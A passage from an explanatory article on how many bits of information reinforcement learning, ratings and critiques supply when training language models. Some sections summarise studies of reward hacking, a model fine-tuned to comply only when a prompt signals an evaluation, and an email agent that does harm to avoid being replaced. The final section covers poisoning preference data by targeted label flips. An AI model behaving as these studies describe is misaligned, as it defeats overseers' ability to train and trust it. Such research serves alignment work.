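Reinforcement learning seems to find much the same opening. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, it raised the probability of "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. Identifying a behaviour with a probability of 0.14 takes 2.8 bits. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. When the untrained model continued an opening written by the trained model, it matched the trained model's accuracy. Longer answers can't be the whole explanation,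 because some other openings produced responses about twice as long but scored worse than no fixed opening.

The word "Okay" has this effect because it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of those data and repeated the mid-training. When forced to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data reached 2.4% accuracy, while the model trained on the edited data reached 37.2%. The opening was the same in both cases, but only the second model had learned to associate it with a useful policy.

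The same idea gives a measure for whole tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use a model's weights, which don't count toward its length. It may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter (a small set of extra weights). Nobody can compute the shortest length, so every measurement is an upper bound.

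On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, a program of 4,358 bits raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B scored no higher than 1.1% with a program of any length. Instruction following required longer programs, and the best scores took slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

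Post-training reduces the number of bits needed. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the finished model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the finished model had already trained on GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the drop.

### Enough room for the labels

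If labels carry few bits, a small set of weights should be able to store everything a model learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + γBA

The scale γ is fixed. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. For Llama-3.1-8B, rank 1 gives about 3 million trainable parameters in total.

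The labels in Thinking Machines' run on maths problems carried at most 320,000 bits, or about 50,000 if each problem has a single right answer. The adapter had about 3 million parameters, almost ten for each of the 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could store about 6 million bits.

A rank-1 adapter must be able to express a good policy as well as have room for the information, and in the experiments it could. On GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, and did so over a wider range of learning rates. Thinking Machines chose Llama for these runs because Qwen's pretraining included data that improve mathematical performance, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B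 on the DeepMath data set, adapters of different sizes learned almost exactly as fast as the full model.

In supervised training on written responses, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept pace at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Thinking Machines estimates that typical text contains around 1 bit of information per token, so 320,000 bits would correspond to only about 320 solutions of 1,000 tokens each. That estimate is for memorising the text, which takes more information than learning the task.

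The reinforcement learning runs never reached a comparable limit, so they show that 3 million parameters are enough but not how many are necessary. Finding the minimum requires testing a much smaller adapter.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues built one, called TinyLoRA. It works as follows:

1. Each weight matrix is split into its main directions, and the top two are kept fixed.
2. A two-by-two matrix remixes those directions. It is a weighted sum of random matrices that never change.
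3. Only the weights of that sum are trained, and many layers share them.

Each trained number therefore adjusts many matrices at once. With 13 numbers stored at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three passes over GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, with four attempts per problem and a reward for each exactly correct answer. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best average over three random seeds. Accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million parameters.

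Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer updated parameters to reach 95% of the full model's performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training changes only the style, for example by making answers longer. A larger model would then have more useful policies that can be specified in a few bits.

The 15-point rise on GSM8K probably overstates what the 13 numbers taught. In a second set of runs, which trained on harder problems and used a different prompt format, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K:

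| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

By this measure, training 13 parameters adds 3.6 points on GSM8K, and much of the original 15-point gain may reflect a better match to the expected answer format. The harder benchmarks still improve, and training 13 parameters achieves about two-thirds of the average gain from full training. But the first and last rows come from an earlier study, so conditions may not match exactly. AMC 2023 also has only 40 problems.

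### Where the other bits are

The 13-parameter run on GSM8K collected 7,500 × 3 × 4 = 90,000 labels, which carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 52,000 given that each problem has one right answer, which limits four attempts to log2 5 bits. The adapter stores 208 bits, so training used more than 400 labels for each bit the adapter could store.

Whatever happened during training, the result is one of at most 2^208 policies, so by the data-processing inequality it holds at most 208 bits about the 7,500 answers in the answer key, or about 0.03 bits per problem. If each answer were a number from 1 to 100, that would be enough to memorise 31 of them. The adapter can't have improved by storing answers, so it must have found a change that helps on many problems at once.

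Trying seven learning rates doesn't add to the 208 bits, because every run ends at one of the same 2^208 policies. But if a developer tried 64 different sets of random matrices and kept the one with the best test score, specifying that set would take 6 more bits.

The 208 bits also specify a policy only in combination with the base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct takes up about 122 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, and using the adapter requires all of them. The same 13 numbers applied to another model would produce a different policy, most likely a useless one. Llama-3 models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they hardly improved with fewer than five.

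Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the bit count is still correct, but the earlier exposure could explain why so few bits were enough. Someone who has practised thousands of word problems may likewise need only a short hint about which method to use. The result is good evidence that a small update can bring out an ability the model already has, but weak evidence that it can create a new one.

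### A guarantee from a short description

A short description also makes it possible to prove that a trained model will do well on new problems. The argument is a version of the PAC-Bayes bound in which the code sets the prior:

1. Take a policy that someone fixed before seeing the training prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, its accuracy on m random prompts exceeds its true accuracy by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²).
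2. At most 2^C policies have descriptions of C bits, so the chance that any of them breaks this limit is at most 2^C · e^(−2mt²).
3. Setting this chance to δ and solving for t gives the largest gap that the developer has to allow for:

t = √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The limit holds however the developer found the policy, because it covers all 2^C possible policies at once. Keeping the gap near 10 percentage points requires about 35 prompts for each bit of description. For the 208-bit adapter and 7,500 problems, the gap is at most about 10 points, ignoring randomness in the model's responses. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters at 16 bits each, the limit would be too loose to be useful.

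Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to models that respond at random. They treat the random draws as an extra input, which makes each response a fixed function of the prompt, the draws and the policy. Their pipeline for Qwen3.5-4B has three stages:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher with a large adapter.
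2. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 parameters writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in them. This is on-policy distillation.
3. Rounding each parameter to one of five values and compressing the result brings the adapter below one kilobyte.

| Domain | Training prompts | Description length in bits | Gap allowed by the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
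| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 11 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 8 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6 points |

The gaps hold with 95% confidence and include small allowances for random responses and for scoring only 4,096 of the prompts. With the gaps subtracted, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's measured accuracy. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

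Some of these gains may again come from learning the format. The untrained model got only about 4% of the database queries right, and the task accepts a query only if it is inside a set pair of markers. The guarantee also applies only to new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

When the small adapter was trained directly by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, attributes the drop to the sparse reward, because a small adapter gets one mark per response from the answer checker but a correction for every token from the teacher.

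But the teacher learned the task from those same sparse rewards. By the data-processing inequality, the student can't get more information about the right answers from the teacher than the teacher has. In both cases, there was a good policy that could be described in under 8,000 bits, and the large adapter made it easier to find. Description length determines how much a developer must specify, which is separate from how hard the policy is to find.

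### Few bits on target, many bits off it

Ord points out, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that reinforcement learning supplies very few bits per unit of computation. One explanation of why it still works so well, the signal-to-noise argument, is that a reward supplies at most one bit, but all of it is about whether the attempt succeeded. Pretraining supplies many bits, but they concern the next token, and most tokens have little to do with success. For the task, the bits unrelated to success are noise that can drown out the useful ones.

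If the argument is right, this is why a few dozen training steps can transform a model's performance on one task while barely changing the rest of its behaviour. It would also mean that reinforcement learning can make changes that are a few bits away from the base model but could never teach a language from scratch.

The TinyLoRA results fit the argument well. With 13 parameters, an adapter can't store both the wording of thousands of solutions and the habits that make them correct. Supervised training rewards the adapter for learning both, while reinforcement learning rewards only the habits. The advantage of reinforcement learning shrinks once the adapter is large enough to store both. However, the solutions used in supervised training came from outside the model, so the 91% and 83% results differ in the source of the training text as well as the kind of signal. Supervised training on the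 model's own successful answers would be a fairer comparison.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how improbable a trained model's reasoning was under the original model. Reinforcement learning left this figure largely unchanged, while supervised training and distillation raised it markedly. The rank-1 part of the reinforcement learning update alone recovered most of the reasoning gains. Both findings suggest that reinforcement learning selects among responses the original model could easily have written, while supervised training changes much more.

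Zhu and colleagues' distillation result conflicts with the idea that fewer bits are always better. The teacher's token-by-token corrections carry far more bits than a binary reward, and they trained the small adapter better. This is compatible with the argument only if most of those bits were about the task, which is plausible because the teacher had already learned it. Extra bits hurt when they concern something else, and a developer who can get more bits about the task should use them.

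A reward also adds noise to the update, so calling it "all signal" is misleading. The label concerns only success, but the update applies it to the whole response. If a correct solution contains a pointless digression, a policy-gradient step makes the digression more likely too. These accidental effects cancel out only over many attempts. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so 90,000 labels reduce it by a factor of 300. This noise may partly explain why storing 208 bits took so many labels, and it is how rewards with no information can still change a policy.

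The prediction that gains stay within the rewarded task holds only partly. When Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three domains, its guaranteed accuracy beat the untrained model's in nine of twelve cases. Training on maths raised guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge by 25.9 points. But both domains require the final answer in a box, so the student may have carried over a formatting habit more than a skill.

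### What is known for human preferences

All of these small-adapter experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Morris and colleagues say their results may not extend beyond maths-style reasoning to areas such as creative writing. None of the studies here trained an adapter of a few hundred bits on people's choices between responses, so the evidence for preferences is less direct.

The closest evidence concerns the size of the weight update. Shiromani (2026, *What a Weight Update Buys*) measured the "leverage" of training stages in released models, meaning how far an update moves the model's token probabilities compared with random weight changes of the same size. DPO stages changed the weights by less than about a thousandth of their overall size and had a leverage between about 400 and 23,000. Leverage was about 5 for supervised training and about 1 for long stretches of pretraining.

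A small update can still take many bits to describe. In three of the DPO stages, 67% to 79% of the stored weights didn't change, but in a model with 7 billion parameters that leaves more than a billion that did. Listing those changes would take billions of bits, and nobody knows how much shorter the best description is. Leverage also depends heavily on the training method. When Shiromani repeated one released DPO stage with a plainer recipe, leverage was about five to six times lower, mostly because of the loss function and the batch size. The choice of preference data accounted for a factor of about two. Zephyr, one of the models in the comparison, learned from GPT-4's judgements rather than human labels.

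Other studies find that preference training changes a model mainly along a few directions. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training using four components of one layer's activity, which account for about 15% of its variance. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) ran DPO with three random seeds and got almost the same weight change each time (similarity above 0.98). *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the effect of DPO as adding one fixed direction to the model's internal state, though it cautions that different examples need not share a direction.

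Writing down one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions takes about 33,000 bits at 8 bits per coordinate. But if the model already has a feature for that direction, such as politeness, a code that lists a thousand such features can specify it in about 10 bits. The true figure is closer to 10 bits if pretraining has already given the model a feature for what the raters want, and closer to 33,000 if it hasn't.

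If a company collects 100,000 comparisons from raters who err 20% of the time, the labels carry at most 28,000 bits (3.5 kilobytes) of information about what the raters want. In principle, an update of that size could hold all of that information. It might not hold everything the model learns, because with DPO it can also learn style and knowledge from responses that other models wrote.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is about correctness, because that is what the score on the training prompts measures for maths problems. A short description would give preference training the same kind of guarantee about agreement with the raters, so a model that had learned a mistake they all share would receive full marks for it.

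## What an overseer can specify through ratings

Even honest raters who never make a mistake can teach a model only what affects their labels. Suppose a developer trains a model on multiple-choice questions and always lists the right answer as option A. A policy that works out the answer and a policy that always picks A both get a thumbs up every time. Each label is equally probable under both policies, so a learner that initially assigns one policy a thousand times the probability of the other will keep that ratio even after a million labels. A single question with the right answer at C would distinguish the policies, because only the first would get a thumbs up.

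### Policies that ratings cannot separate

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) tried this with a language model. The reward was correct on every training question, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case that is harder to fix. If all the labels are correct, a model may learn to predict either the truth or what the human engineer would say, and both policies are optimal in training. To distinguish them, an overseer needs a correct label on a question that the engineer would get wrong.

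Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formally defines two hypotheses about a finished model as equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution of everything the tester can observe. Equivalent hypotheses may still predict different behaviour outside the test. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when a prompt conveyed the same thing without the explicit signal.

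Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every score is ten points higher, but it matters when the reward functions agree on the rated prompts and favour different behaviour elsewhere.

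In that case, how the learner generalizes depends only on its prior, which for a language model comes from earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using demonstrations instead of ratings. They first trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

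An overseer can therefore use written explanations to set the prior. Li and colleagues tested this on an AI email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent the replacement. Qwen2.5-32B acted harmfully 68% of the time. Training on good conversations that included written reasoning lowered this rate to 48%. Training first on documents explaining the intended values, then on conversations, lowered it to 5%.

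The prior also matters when the labels carry some information. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, starting from either Llama or Gemma. Each model then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about freedom and achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher.

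With 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons from a larger data set to remove most of it, and they still did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two. Specifying a choice between love and freedom takes only one bit, so the labels could carry more than enough information. The gap more likely persisted because few of the comparisons had much to do with that choice.

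### Rare failures

A rater can report a failure only if it occurs. If a behaviour appears in a fraction q of samples, m labels reporting whether it is present carry at most m · h(q) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 samples, about ten of 100,000 labels will report it, and the full set carries at most 147 bits. Nearly all of those bits identify which samples contained the failure, since picking out ten samples from 100,000 takes about 144 bits. This information can help a learner work out what triggers the failure, but the learner has only about ten examples of it.

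If raters mislabel even 1% of samples, the ten real cases are mixed with about 1,000 false alarms, and the limit falls from 147 bits to 65. The labels also carry less information as training makes the failure rarer. Once the failure occurs only once in 100,000 samples, the next 100,000 samples contain one failure on average, and their labels carry at most 18 bits.

A failure that occurs once in a million samples has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 samples. But deployed models process billions of prompts a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), so users could encounter that failure thousands of times daily.

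An overseer can get more information by searching for prompts that make the failure common. On prompts where it occurs half the time, 147 labels can carry as many bits as the 100,000 did. Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability that a prompt produces the harmful output. This distinguishes a prompt with a 1% chance of harm from one with a one-in-a-million chance, which a single sample usually would not. They extrapolated from the highest probabilities among 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests. The method works only for a failure that someone has thought to measure.

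### Conditional rules and many-sided values

Suppose a pharmacy wants its chatbot to give adults the standard dose of a painkiller but refer children to a pharmacist, and one prompt in 10,000 comes from a child. A chatbot that always gives the dose and one that gives it to everyone except children would get the same labels on all but about ten of 100,000 prompts. The labels on adults' prompts rule out broad exceptions, such as referring everyone who writes a short message. But if all ten children mentioned school, the labels couldn't distinguish "refer children" from "refer children who mention school".

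Rules with several conditions can need far more bits. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the user is a child, is pregnant or takes other medicines, form 1,024 combinations. If the right answer in each combination is independent of the others, the rule takes 1,024 bits to specify, and raters must see every combination at least once. If each circumstance either always calls for a referral or has no effect, the rule takes only 10 bits. The overseer can then test each circumstance with one well-chosen prompt, provided the learner is limited to rules of this form.

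Anthropic has catalogued 3,307 values that its Claude models express in use. If every order of priority were equally likely, specifying one ranking of them all would take about 33,900 bits. Raters who err 20% of the time would need to make at least 122,000 comparisons to provide that much information, even if every comparison were perfectly chosen. A single ranking may also be too simple, because honesty might outweigh kindness in a medical report but not in a birthday speech. If the priority within each of the roughly 5.5 million pairs of values had to be specified separately, the total would be about 5.5 million bits. Pretraining reduces these totals by making some priorities much more likely than others before rating begins.

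Very few labels can be enough to train a broad trait into a model that already represents it. *HistoiresMorales* (Leteno, Proskurina et al., 2025) used short stories that each include a moral and an immoral action. DPO on 84 pairs visibly changed a language model's preferences, and 840 pairs made it favour moral actions, or immoral ones, almost every time, depending on which were labelled as better. If a developer always labels the moral action as better, all the other labels can be predicted from the first. The 840 labels together carry only 1 bit about which kind of action the developer wants, and those after the first only push the policy further in the same direction. The change has a short description length for this model because pretraining had already taught it to tell moral actions from immoral ones.

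### What users notice and automated judges miss

AI judges are cheaper than people, but they can report only the problems they detect. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether feedback helps a model fix errors that it would otherwise leave in place. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, mainly in programming and maths, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors of four kinds:

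- It swapped a cause with its effect.
- It removed an essential detail. For example, a command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users.
- It replaced a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one.
- It reversed a logical condition, so that only people who were not administrators could install a program.

This produced 2,000 faulty answers. Gemini also wrote user-style feedback at three levels of detail. A model then revised the answers with or without this feedback, and a stronger Gemini model checked whether each revision fixed the error.

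| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the most detailed feedback, but the improvement is similar. Learning only that the answer was wrong produced about a third of the improvement from full instructions. This one-bit message helped only because the revising model didn't know that every answer in the test contained an error.

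The experiment shows how useful accurate feedback can be, but not how often users supply it. Gemini had inserted the errors itself, so the feedback could describe them exactly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also tested complaints from 1,000 real conversations. Including the complaint raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain, because the automated check agreed with human annotators much less than it had on the inserted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

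A filter judged that only 47.9% of real complaints should affect answers to everyone who asked the same question. In one example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and only later wanted it to be vegan. That complaint gives information about one person's target, which is the situation where Cao's floor on risk applies.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then examined cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, so a judge shown both revisions should have preferred it. For the inserted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it in 54.6% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and in 80.9% when Qwen had. For real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. In the remaining cases, the judge preferred the faulty revision or called a tie.

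The judge could detect these errors when they were the only difference between two answers, and it preferred the original to its corrupted copy at least 96.6% of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave too much weight to style.

Judges also tended to miss the errors that models couldn't fix. When judging Qwen's revisions, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix by itself and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback. A policy trained on labels from a similar model may therefore get the least information about the mistakes it most needs help with. A user who has seen the code fail has evidence that neither model has.

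### Ceilings of wider channels

Other kinds of feedback allow more possible messages than a thumbs up or down, which raises the ceiling:

| Feedback on one response | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 |
| Which of 20 steps is the first wrong one, if any | 4.4 |
| Right or wrong for each of 20 steps | 20 |
| A teacher's preferred token at each of 300 positions | 5,160 |
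| Written critique of 1,024 tokens | 17,600 |

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the figure for critiques in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the same size used in the figure for the teacher. They stress that the critique figure measures how much information the text could carry, not how much useful information it contains. Most strings of 1,024 tokens are gibberish, and most of the wording of a sensible critique has nothing to do with what the rater wants.

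Raters can also reduce the information in a score by using the scale unevenly. If they give 80% of responses a 10 and spread the rest evenly over the other nine scores, a score carries at most 1.4 bits, compared with 3.3 if they used all ten scores equally often.

### Graded scores

A graded score can record how much better one response is than another, which a single comparison leaves out. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points, while model B's answers to two other prompts are slightly better, by 0.2 points each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall.

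If raters always pick the better response, their labels would be the same even if the medical correction were worth only 0.1 points. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons can always find the best available model. Raters' error rates would reveal little about the difference in value between the two corrections, because raters would almost never prefer a spelling mistake or a dangerous error to its correction. Most data sets also compare each pair only once.

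These trade-offs are unavoidable in training. In one DPO run, the loss was higher after training than before on 27% of the validation prompts. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay for the better response, and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs. Each judgement took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

A model trained on the amounts raters said they would pay for improvements predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. Some of that advantage probably arises because only the first model had learned the scale used in the test. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. The raters never paid, so the amounts may not match what the improvements were worth to them.

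### Step-by-step ratings

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step. Their measure of learning difficulty grows as S^L with pass-or-fail labels, but only as S · L if the learner finds out which step went wrong first. For ten steps with four options each, all equally likely, the solution takes 20 bits to specify:

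| Feedback after each failed attempt | Ceiling in bits | Most failures before the learner knows the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| First wrong step | 3.5 | 30 |
| First wrong step and its correction | 5.0 | 10 |
| Full solution | 20 | 1 |

Between the top two rows, the ceiling rises by a factor of 3.5, but the number of failures falls by a factor of 35,000, because the two kinds of feedback use different fractions of their ceilings. A first attempt almost certainly fails, so a pass-or-fail label on it carries 0.00002 bits, while the position of the first wrong step carries 1.08 bits.

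Real models don't guess each step at random, so the advantage of step ratings is smaller in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a large reward model to rate both individual steps and whole solutions to maths problems. Step ratings gave better results at every amount of data tested. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many samples as step labels for a chain of n steps. For 20 steps the formula gives 6.7, which matches the paper's measured ratio.

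*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) disputes that step ratings have an inherent statistical advantage. It shows that if the data cover the possible actions well enough, step and outcome labels are equivalent up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. A ratio of n/ln n is within that limit, so the two theorems are compatible, but a 6.7-fold saving still matters to someone paying raters. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds that outcome labels can become insufficient in long chains where the coverage condition fails.

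Step labels can also be redundant. If one wrong step makes every later step wrong, labels on all 20 steps show only where the first mistake is, if any, so they carry at most 4.4 bits instead of 20. *The Deterministic Horizon* therefore recommends step ratings only when a developer can verify that the steps are not redundant.

One binary label can be more useful than another if it better reflects what the overseer wants. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, whole-solution labels from the large reward model worked better than labels from checking the final answer. Both kinds of label were binary, but a final-answer check also passes solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

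### Written critiques and per-token guidance

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with critiques from a much larger Qwen model. The model received critiques only during training, because users want a good answer on the first try. One method trained the model to give its revised answer straight away, and the other trained it to predict the critique.

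On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, the model's accuracy rose from 5.8% to 37.3% with pass-or-fail rewards, and to 80.2% and 88.0% with the two critique methods. The critique methods had a smaller advantage on MATH-500, where they gave 54.8% and 56.7%, compared with 52.6% for rewards alone. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the first critique method did worse.

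When the model only read critiques between attempts during ordinary reinforcement learning, its first answers to the puzzles were right 35.2% of the time, no better than with rewards alone. The critic was a far more capable model, so where critiques did help, some of the gain probably came from its knowledge of how to solve the problems, as it would with a demonstration.

Ye and colleagues controlled for the critic's knowledge by using the same AI critic, with the same written criteria, for both kinds of feedback. In one version, the critic gave a score from 1 to 10. In the other, it wrote general lessons from each response, a copy of the original model read them, and the policy learned to match that copy's probabilities for each token. When Qwen3-8B was its own critic, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.5% to 37.3% with scores and to 40.0% with lessons. With GPT-4o as the critic, scores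 did slightly better than lessons on AlpacaEval (38.2% against 37.4%), but lessons did better on the other four benchmarks.

Lessons improved results on the training prompts less than scores did, but they gave larger gains on new prompts. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on scores encouraged the model to exploit quirks in the scoring.

In Ye and colleagues' tests on a smaller Qwen model, more text didn't always help. Performance on held-out conversations was 67.7 with scores, 67.9 when the teacher read the full critique and 68.6 when it read only the lessons. The full critique also lowered accuracy on a separate test of instruction following from 68.0% to 64.6%, while the lessons raised it slightly. They think the full critique made the teacher more inclined to evaluate than to answer, and that the policy copied this. In another version, the critic picked one of ten fixed pieces of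 advice, a choice that carries at most 3.3 bits, the same as the score, and performance was 66.3.

Per-token guidance is limited by the information the teacher has. In Ye and colleagues' method, the teacher and the policy start as the same model, so the lessons are the only outside information, however many tokens the teacher corrects. A larger teacher can also add information the policy lacks.

The policy also learns things from the teacher that the rater never asked for. When Ye and colleagues replaced the teacher after each pass through the data with the latest version of the policy, Qwen3-8B's score on held-out conversations rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its accuracy on the instruction-following test fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. Adding general prompts, with the original model as their teacher, brought accuracy back to 79.9% without lowering the conversation score.

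## What an adversary can specify through ratings

A label has the same effect on training whether the rater wants to improve the model or corrupt it. Each rating carries at most one bit in either case, but a few bits can select a large change if pretraining has made that change easy to specify. The adversary may have the easier job, because an honest overseer wants good behaviour on every subject, including ones that raters rarely see, while an adversary may only want the model to make one false claim or speak favourably of one product.

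### What the adversary controls

The proof that a label carries at most one bit assumes that nobody who knows the target influences the text. That is true of a paid rater who receives finished pairs. It isn't true of a chatbot user, who writes the prompt and so affects the response, or of someone who contributes whole comparisons to a public data set. Text can carry far more information than the label:

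| What the adversary chooses | Ceiling in bits per comparison | Typical bits if the text is ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| The label | 1 | 1 |
| The label and a 50-token prompt | 801 | 151 |
| The label, the prompt and two 300-token responses | 10,401 | 1,951 |

The ceilings allow 16 bits per token, and the last column allows 3.

Someone who can only flip labels can also convey information by choosing which ones to flip. An intruder who can flip any 100 labels in a data set of 100,000 has about 2^1,136 patterns to choose from, or about 11 bits per flip.

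### Flipping labels

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask how many labels an adversary must change to make training produce a chosen reward function. In their main analysis, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the adversary can't alter the prompts or responses.

Let d be the list of changes that some known attack makes to the labels. The reward model has only as many weights as features, so it registers only part of d. Call that part Pd. The number of changes needed to reach the same reward function is then at least

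(sum of the squared entries of Pd) / (largest entry of Pd, ignoring sign)

Suppose length is the only feature, and each of 1,000 comparisons is between a longer and a shorter answer, with the same difference in length every time. Raters chose the shorter answer 600 times, and the adversary wants the model to be indifferent to length. The share of labels favouring long answers has to rise by 0.1, so every entry of Pd is 0.1, and the bound is 1,000 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 100 changes. An attack that flipped 300 labels towards long answers and 200 towards short ones would have the same effect with five times as many flips. This redundancy is greatest when there are few features and many comparisons, which Kusaka and colleagues describe as the usual situation in practice.

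A developer can use the bound to see which reward functions an untrusted rater might reach with k labels. The bound is idealised because the theory assumes the adversary can change the probability of a label, for example from 0.6 to 0.7, while most data sets have a single label per pair.

Targeted flips do more damage than the same number of random errors. If 500 of 100,000 labels concern one medicine and all are correct, flipping 300 of them reverses the majority verdict on it. Flipping 300 of the 100,000 labels at random would change only one or two of those 500. Training methods that correct for random errors may therefore fail against an adversary. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that one such method did well under random flips but lost its advantage under targeted ones. Another method gives more weight to easy pairs, which backfires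 if the adversary has flipped those pairs. Two methods designed for shifts in the data held up better, but even without an attack they didn't reproduce the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data.

### Enforcing a whole policy

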